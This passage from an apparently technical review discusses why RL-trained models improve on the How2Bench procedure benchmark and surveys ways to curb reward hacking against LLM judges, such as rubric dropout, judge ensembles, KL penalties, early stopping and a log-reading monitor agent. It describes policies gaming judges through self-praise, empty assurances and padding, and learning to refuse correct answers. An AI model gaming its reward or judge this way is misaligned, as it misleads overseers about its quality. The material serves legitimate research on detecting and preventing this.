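These results rule out the explanation that the models only learned to number their steps and count them correctly. They are weaker evidence against the models having learned a style that How2Judge scores highly. A fully pretrained model knows more about property sales and plumbing, but it can also write in more styles. In the experiments with planted biases, a feature that Qwen3-4B could easily produce on request usually spread quickly once the policy began to exploit it. A more capable model might therefore also be better at exploiting a judge.

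Another reason the gains might grow with pretraining is that GRPO gets no signal about the verdict from a group in which all eight answers fail, and a weak model produces more such groups. A stronger model would therefore learn faster from almost any judge, including one that rewards the wrong qualities. Re-scoring the procedures from each copy with GPT 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro would help identify gains that came from How2Judge's own preferences, because those gains should shrink. Chang and colleagues report external scores only for the three main runs.

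### Training on one topic

For another test of the format explanation, Chang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on procedures from a single topic and tested it on all 14. They chose two topics whose goals differ widely in meaning, science and dining. The table gives the gains in points, as scored by How2Judge:

| Test topic | Trained on all topics | Trained on science only | Trained on dining only |
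|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 topics | 10.10 | 9.41 | 5.55 |
| Science, maths and technology | 6.92 | 8.42 | 1.90 |
| Food and dining | 9.94 | 7.53 | 8.13 |
| Crime and law | 15.65 | 14.94 | 8.72 |
| Art and design | 8.84 | 11.24 | 2.74 |
| Home and hobbies | 8.22 | 5.21 | 7.82 |

Each topic has 500 test items, so its score before or after training has a standard error of about 2 points, and small differences between topics don't mean much. The overall scores are more precise, but the 0.7-point gap between training on everything and training on science alone could still easily be chance. The 4.6-point gap for dining is too large to come from the choice of test items, though repeating the training run might give a different result.

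Chang and colleagues stated in advance that if the gains came mainly from format, they should spread to all topics, whatever topic the model had trained on. The results are mixed. The dining run counts against the format explanation, because it produced only about half the full gain even though its requests used the same format. But the science run gave 93% of the full gain, as the format explanation predicts, so on its own it is poor evidence for their case against that explanation.

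The science run makes it unlikely that the models gained by learning new facts about each topic. Training on laboratory and classroom procedures can't have taught Qwen3-8B much about property law, yet its score on crime and law rose by 14.9 points, almost as much as when the training included legal procedures. Its gain on science was smaller than its average gain of 9.5 points on the other 13 topics, so most of what it learned wasn't specific to science.

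One possibility is that the model learned a general skill in writing procedures. It may already have known that co-owners get time to respond before a flat sale, and learned from science procedures to include waiting times and other conditions. If so, developers could improve instructions on many topics with data from only a few. Science procedures often depend on exact amounts, times and prerequisites, which might explain why training on them improved the skill more than training on recipes did.

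The other possibility is that the model learned a general skill at satisfying How2Judge. The judge uses the same instructions for every topic, so a phrase or level of detail that raises the score of a chemistry experiment would probably also raise the score of a legal procedure. Training on science could then raise scores in law without producing better procedures. If such habits were easier to discover in science than in recipes, they could also explain the weaker dining run.

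The experiment can't distinguish between these two possibilities because How2Judge both trained the models and scored them. Re-scoring the main runs suggests that a large part of the overall gain isn't specific to How2Judge, but it can't show which part carried over from science to law. A direct test would have people who know property law compare legal procedures written before and after the science-only training, without seeing the references.

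### Recalling the source pages

The last explanation is memorization. How2Bench comes from public web pages, and many models were probably pretrained on some of them. A model that had memorized a page could write out its steps without being able to work out a procedure itself.

Chang and colleagues controlled how often two models saw particular pages. They took fully pretrained copies of Olmo 3 7B and 32B and trained each on another 10 billion tokens of text, in which each chosen page appeared 0, 1, 3, 6 or 10 times. They then extracted 13,500 procedures from the pages, 2,700 for each level of exposure, and had the models write their own versions.

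To check that the models had learned the pages, they measured *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ log pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens in the text and pᵢ is the probability the model assigns to token i given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between 10 equally likely tokens. A perplexity of 1 means it predicts every token with certainty.

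| Times the model saw the page | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B: perplexity | 10.4 | 8.5 | 6.1 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B: How2Judge score | 14.0 | 17.3 | 15.8 | 15.7 | 16.5 |
| Olmo 3 32B: perplexity | 8.0 | 6.0 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Olmo 3 32B: How2Judge score | 33.3 | 39.3 | 39.4 | 38.1 | 37.9 |

After ten exposures, the 7B model had nearly memorised the pages. Its perplexity on them was 1.4, equivalent to giving each correct token a probability of about 71%. But it scored only 2.5 points higher on them than on pages it hadn't seen, and the largest rise at any level of exposure was 3.3 points. For the 32B model, the largest rise was 6.1 points.

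Nearly all of the benefit came from the first exposure to the pages. With 2,700 procedures in each group, the standard error of a difference between groups is about 1 point for the smaller model and 1.3 points for the larger one, so the first rise is probably not due to chance. Further exposures made the models much better at predicting the pages but no better at writing the procedures. If reciting the pages were a good way to pass, scores should have kept rising as perplexity fell.

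One reason may be that GPT-4.1 had rewritten the goals and condensed the steps, so a model could know the original text well and still not connect it with the request. Ai2 saw something similar while developing the Olmo 3 models. Its training data contained all of GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, but removing it improved the score. The Ai2 report repeats another group's explanation that the leaked problems were in a different format from the test. Leaked data did raise scores substantially on some other benchmarks, so the small effect on procedures isn't a general rule.

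The experiment suggests an upper limit on how much memory contributes to a How2Bench score, at least for models of these sizes. The larger model benefited about twice as much as the smaller one, so the effect could be even greater in the biggest commercial models.

The memory experiment is less direct evidence about the gains from reinforcement learning, because Chang and colleagues scored its models without training them against How2Judge. They had also kept close matches to the test items out of the reinforcement learning data, so that training is unlikely to have made models memorize many of the test pages. It could, however, have taught a model to make better use of what it had already memorized. To check, researchers could apply the same reinforcement learning to the models from the memory experiment. If recall were behind the gains, scores should rise more on pages a model had seen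 ten times than on pages it had never seen.

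## Methods that limit overfitting to the training judge

Developers can try to stop a policy from exploiting its judge by changing the judge, the reward, the criteria or the length of training. For procedures, Chang and colleagues compared several judges with human labels and tested a length reward. Researchers have tried the other methods only on medicine, science, instruction following, research reports, school mathematics and factual questions.

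### Choosing a judge

Mahmoud and colleagues chose their weak and strong training judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B, from a longer list of candidates. The table shows how often some of these agreed with the panel's majority on an untrained model's answers:

| Judge | Agreement, medicine | Agreement, science | False passes, medicine | False passes, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 93.0% | 4.4% | 4.1% |
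| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 92.1% | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 90.8% | 5.0% | 5.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 75.8% | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 67.5% | 37.1% | 31.0% |

Larger judges are not reliably more accurate. GPT-OSS-20B comes within two points of a model six times as large, while Qwen3-30B-A3B, which is larger than GPT-OSS-20B, accepts far too many unmet criteria. The prompt may partly explain this, because it asked for verdicts on the whole rubric at once. Zhang and colleagues found that a small judge is more lenient when prompted this way than when it judges each criterion separately.

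Mahmoud and colleagues also compared judges with medical and scientific experts, using about 3,200 expert labels in each subject. They measured agreement with macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives met and unmet criteria equal weight. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, about the same as the panel's members. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5. The two judges differed by 4 to 6 points on ordinary answers, but they differed much more in how far the policies exploited them.

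A more accurate judge doesn't always train a better policy. Zhang and colleagues trained two policies of 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters with different judges and had GPT-OSS-120B score them on four medical and scientific tests. In five of eight comparisons, a 3-billion-parameter judge that gave its verdict before explaining it produced a better policy than a 20-billion-parameter judge that explained first, and one comparison was a tie. Asking the larger judge for a score from 0 to 10 instead of true or false made it less accurate, but the policies it trained did better in seven of eight comparisons. The likely reason is that finer scores produce fewer ties, so GRPO can learn from more groups.

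Many of these differences are no larger than the variation between runs. Zhang and colleagues also measured accuracy against three stronger models, so their results don't directly show whether the judge that agrees most with people is the best one to train with.

For procedures, GPT 5 is the obvious choice for a stronger training judge. Using it to judge all the answers in one *How2Everything* run would cost about 69 dollars, which isn't prohibitive. But it was only slightly more accurate than How2Judge, and developers who trained with it could no longer use it as an external judge.

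### Scoring each answer on part of the rubric

A fixed rubric rewards the same things at every step, so a trick that satisfies one criterion pays every time. Yang and colleagues designed Rubric Dropout to make such tricks less reliable:

1. The policy writes 16 answers to a request.
2. A program randomly drops a set share of the request's criteria, such as half, but always keeps at least three.
3. The judge grades each answer on the full rubric in one call.
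4. Each answer's reward is the weight of the kept criteria it meets, divided by the total weight of the kept criteria.
5. GRPO calculates advantages as usual, and the program makes a new selection at the next training step.

Evaluation always uses the full rubric. Suppose the rubric for the flat sale has six criteria, and the policy writes one polished answer without the waiting period and one plain answer with it:

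| Criterion | Weight | Polished, no wait | Plain, with wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notifies every co-owner in writing | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Waits before selling | 5 | No | Yes |
| Gives the wait as 30 days | 2 | No | Yes |
| Keeps the receipt | 1 | Yes | No |
| Uses clear language | 1 | Yes | No |
| Is well organised | 1 | Yes | No |
| **Full score** | **13** | **6/13 = 0.46** | **10/13 = 0.77** |

If the program keeps the two criteria about waiting and the one about organisation, the plain answer gets 7/8 and the polished one 1/8. If it keeps the written notice, the receipt and the clear language, the polished answer gets 5/5 and the plain one 3/5. Across the 20 ways to keep three of the six criteria, the plain answer scores higher in 13, ties in 3 and scores lower in 4, so training still favours it overall, though less consistently.

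All the answers in a group must be scored on the same selection of criteria. Otherwise the polished answer could get 1.0 on the easy criteria while the plain one got 0.88 on the hard ones, and GRPO would reinforce the faulty procedure because the two were scored on different criteria. With a shared selection, the division in step 4 also affects every answer equally, so it cancels when GRPO standardises the rewards.

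On average, dropping a share *f* of the criteria at random just shrinks each answer's lead over its group by that share. What changes is the noise, which has a variance of

f(1 − f) · Σ wₖ² δₖ²

Here wₖ is a criterion's weight and δₖ is the difference between the answer's verdict on it (1 or 0) and the group's average. Suppose two answers each lead their group by 5 points, the first because of one criterion worth 5 points and the second because of five criteria worth 1 point each. With half the criteria dropped, both leads average 2.5 points, but the standard deviation is 2.5 for the first answer and 1.1 for the second. Noise slows learning, so the policy should learn broad improvements faster than tricks aimed at one criterion. Yang and colleagues present this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

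The same effect could be harmful for procedures, because a critical step is often scored by a single heavily weighted criterion. In the flat sale, dropout would add the most noise to the reward for including the waiting period. Yang and colleagues mention exempting some criteria from dropout but haven't tested it.

They tested the method with the same judges and benchmarks as in their runs without dropout. These are the external judge's average scores from step 400 to 600:

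| Subject and model size | No dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medicine, 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medicine, 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science, 8 billion | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science, 4 billion | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science, 1.7 billion | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The largest gains are 3 points in medicine and 7 in science. The medical gain appeared in only one of Yang and colleagues' two runs of that setting. The other averaged 23.1, slightly below the run without dropout. The science gains are larger and appear at every model size, but each comes from a single run.

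Dropout slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. In the 8-billion-parameter science runs, the external score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 without dropout, and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak of 67.5 would have given a score about 10 points higher than continuing to train with dropout. Dropout is most useful to developers who can't tell when to stop training.

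Dropping 60% of the criteria in medicine lowered the score by 0.5 points, perhaps because too little of the rubric remained. Yang and colleagues also tried POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria on which a group's answers differ. It lowered the score by 1.2 points, possibly because it put more pressure on the criteria the policy was already exploiting.

### Dropping similar criteria together

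Rubrics often contain overlapping criteria. One rubric in the medical training data concerns nursemaid's elbow, an injury common in small children, and three of its 16 criteria ask about the age at which it becomes rare. If a program drops eight criteria at random, it has a 10% chance of dropping all three. Otherwise, at least one remains and rewards the same content.

Block Dropout keeps or drops similarly worded criteria together. Before training, a program links pairs of criteria whose wording is more similar than a set threshold. With half the rubric dropped, Yang and colleagues found that Block Dropout raised the external score by 0.8 to 2.8 points over ordinary dropout in all six combinations of subject and model size. However, the 2.8-point gain comes from the medical setting they ran twice, and in the other pair of runs Block Dropout was 1.1 points worse.

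Neither method works with the reward in *How2Everything*, because dropping the judge's single verdict would leave only format and length. Turning each reference step into a criterion could solve this. How2Judge already lists the steps involved in each failure, so a program could produce the separate verdicts without extra judge calls. But people agreed much less about where a procedure first fails than about whether it fails, so these verdicts would probably be noisier. Harmful additions would need a separate criterion because they match no reference step. Whenever the program dropped the criterion for the waiting period, a procedure for selling a flat could omit that step and still get full marks.

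### Using several judges

Averaging several judges' scores reduces errors that only one of them makes. If one of four judges adds 0.4 to the score for a warm closing remark, the average rises by only 0.1, which a policy would probably take longer to exploit. The average still rises by the full 0.4 if all four judges make the same error.

Researchers tried this with reward models in 2023. Yang and colleagues cite two of the papers, whose titles summarise the results. Coste and colleagues' paper is *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. According to the subtitle of Eisenstein and colleagues' *Helping or Herding?*, ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

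Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics without using the correct answers. The reward was the log-probability that a judge would answer "Yes" when asked whether a solution was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly matching training with the correct answers. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, and the solutions filled with empty assurances that the answer had to be right. Averaging the scores of four judges (the model being trained and three others) made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed.

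Giving the judge the correct answer for 1% of the questions almost prevented the collapse, and giving it for 10% kept accuracy stable. The logarithm in the reward may explain why so few answers were enough. Raising the probability of "Yes" from 0.9 to 0.99 adds only about 0.1 to the reward, but if a judge that has the correct answer gives a wrong response a probability of 0.001, the reward is −6.9. How2Judge has a reference for every request, but some references are wrong. The closest equivalent to known correct answers would be a small set of procedures that people had successfully carried out.

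Judges can also share a bias against a category of correct answers. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know" when unsure. One strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. After training, Llama 3.1 8B refused to name 98% of the former capitals it knew before, although those questions were not in the training set. A majority vote of five judges rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 answers, and the two models trained on it refused to name 85% and 95% of these capitals.

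By contrast, wrong answers that a judge accepted one at a time had little effect on new questions. This supports the distinction between random and systematic errors, and it suggests that a panel would fail on procedures where its judges share a systematic error. If all the judges gave low scores to some type of sound procedure, for example, a policy could learn to avoid it, and the average pass rate might hardly change.

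Developers could also accept an answer only if every judge passes it. On the 200 human-labelled procedures, How2Judge passed 20 faulty ones and GPT 5 passed 16. Given the overlap in their errors, requiring both to pass a procedure would have let through between 9 and 16 faulty ones. It would also have rejected up to 7 more sound procedures than How2Judge alone.

### Changing the criteria during training

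A rubric written before training can't cover habits the policy develops later. Mahmoud and colleagues describe a method, *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei et al., 2025), that revises the rubric during training by comparing pairs of answers. *DR Tulu* (Shao et al., 2025) trains a model for long research tasks, also using rubrics that evolve during training.

A simpler approach is to penalise tricks that developers already know about. *AdvancedIF* (He et al., 2025) reports that models trained to follow instructions wrote long evaluations of their own answers to mislead the judge, and it adds criteria against this behaviour. The penalty has to be larger than the score the trick adds, because the judge may miss some cases. If self-praise adds 0.5 to the score and the judge spots it 80% of the time, a penalty of 0.5 still leaves the policy with an average gain of 0.1.

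A fixed list of penalties doesn't catch new tricks, and someone has to write it, which is why Yang and colleagues preferred to leave the rubric unchanged. Updating the rubric can catch new tricks, but a score of 0.7 at step 500 then means something different from a score of 0.7 at step 100, so developers need a fixed rubric to measure progress. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest both approaches but haven't tested either.

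How2Judge sometimes passes vague steps even though its prompt counts severe vagueness as a failure, so adding another rule to the prompt might help less than training the judge on more examples. Developers could collect procedures written by a trained policy, find those that How2Judge passes and people reject, and retrain the judge on them. Further training of the policy might then exploit other weaknesses in the judge, so developers would probably have to repeat the process.

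### Limiting drift from the starting model

Many training runs subtract a penalty for the policy's KL divergence, or drift, from the untrained model:

objective = reward − β · KL

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. Keeping the policy close to its starting point limits how much strange behavior it can develop, but also how much it can improve.

Gao and colleagues' curve for the gold score gives a rough idea of the trade-off. If the score peaks at distance d*, a policy at x times that distance keeps a share x(1 − ln x) of the largest possible gain. At half the distance it keeps 85%, and at twice the distance 61%. A limit that is too strict therefore loses less of the gain than one that is too loose by the same factor. But developers can't locate the peak without some measure of true quality.

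A penalty alone doesn't always prevent overfitting to the training judge. Mahmoud and colleagues used β = 0.01 in all their runs, and the policies still exploited the weak judge. Yue and Vance used β = 0.2, and their models still stopped naming former capitals. Neither team varied the penalty, so their results can't show how much it helped.

### Stopping without an external judge

Stopping training at the right time can help more than changing the reward, but checking the policy with an external judge throughout training costs money. Mahmoud and colleagues avoid that cost with a measure that needs no judge, the *self-internalization gap*. It is the difference between the log-probabilities that the policy gives its rubric-guided answers without the rubric and with it. In the four main runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's score over training was between 0.91 and 0.97. In medical runs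 with the weak judge, the gap peaked at the same step as the panel's score for the policies with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and 75 steps earlier for the one with 32 billion. Stopping at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13% of the panel's score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the training judge's peak. The benefit was small because these policies had declined only slightly, and it could be much larger in a run like those in Yang and colleagues' science experiments.

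The gap would be misleading if the answers written with the rubric got worse during training. Mahmoud and colleagues checked this with the panel, whose scores for those answers stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine. Answer length doesn't explain the pattern either, since answers grew most under the weak judge, where the gap stopped closing.

Nobody has reported trying this on procedures, and it isn't obvious what would replace the rubric. The judge's list of critical failures is nearly the same for every request, so it would give the policy little information about any particular one. Putting the reference procedure in the instructions would mostly measure how well the policy predicts the reference's wording, and in *How2Everything* that kind of measure did not reliably predict the judge's scores.

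### An agent that reads the training log

Wang and colleagues built a language-model agent that looks for reward hacking in the record of a training run. It sees the requests, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the clean scores or the planted bias. It compares early and late answers, forms a hypothesis about what has changed, measures how common that feature is at different steps, and narrows down when it began to spread. They tested the agent on the six runs in which a policy had exploited a planted bias:

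| Task and feature | Start of exploitation | Range of plausible starts | Agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, wording | 116 | 115–161 | 132 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 | 301–443 | 383 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 482 |
| HealthBench, tone | 68 | 68–79 | 75 |
| HealthBench, wording | 91 | 91–95 | 86 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 454 |

Four estimates fall within the range, and the other two are 5 and 6 steps early. Analysing a run cost about 5 cents. A simpler monitor that read the model's reasoning and answers at 16 fixed steps missed the exploitation in three of the six runs, and showing it the scores didn't help.

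These conditions favoured the agent. Each run had one planted bias with a recognisable pattern, and the agent had the complete log, including late answers in which the trick was common. Developers who want to stop a run in time would have to recognise the trick while it was still rare. The test also could not measure false alarms, because the policy exploited the bias in all six runs.

The agent hasn't been tried on procedures either. It should easily notice answers growing to 1.5 times their usual length, as they did without the length reward, but a word count would also show this. Missing details would be harder to find because vague steps can be worded differently, such as "appropriate cycling conditions" in a laboratory procedure and "cook until done" in a recipe, leaving no shared phrase for the agent to count.
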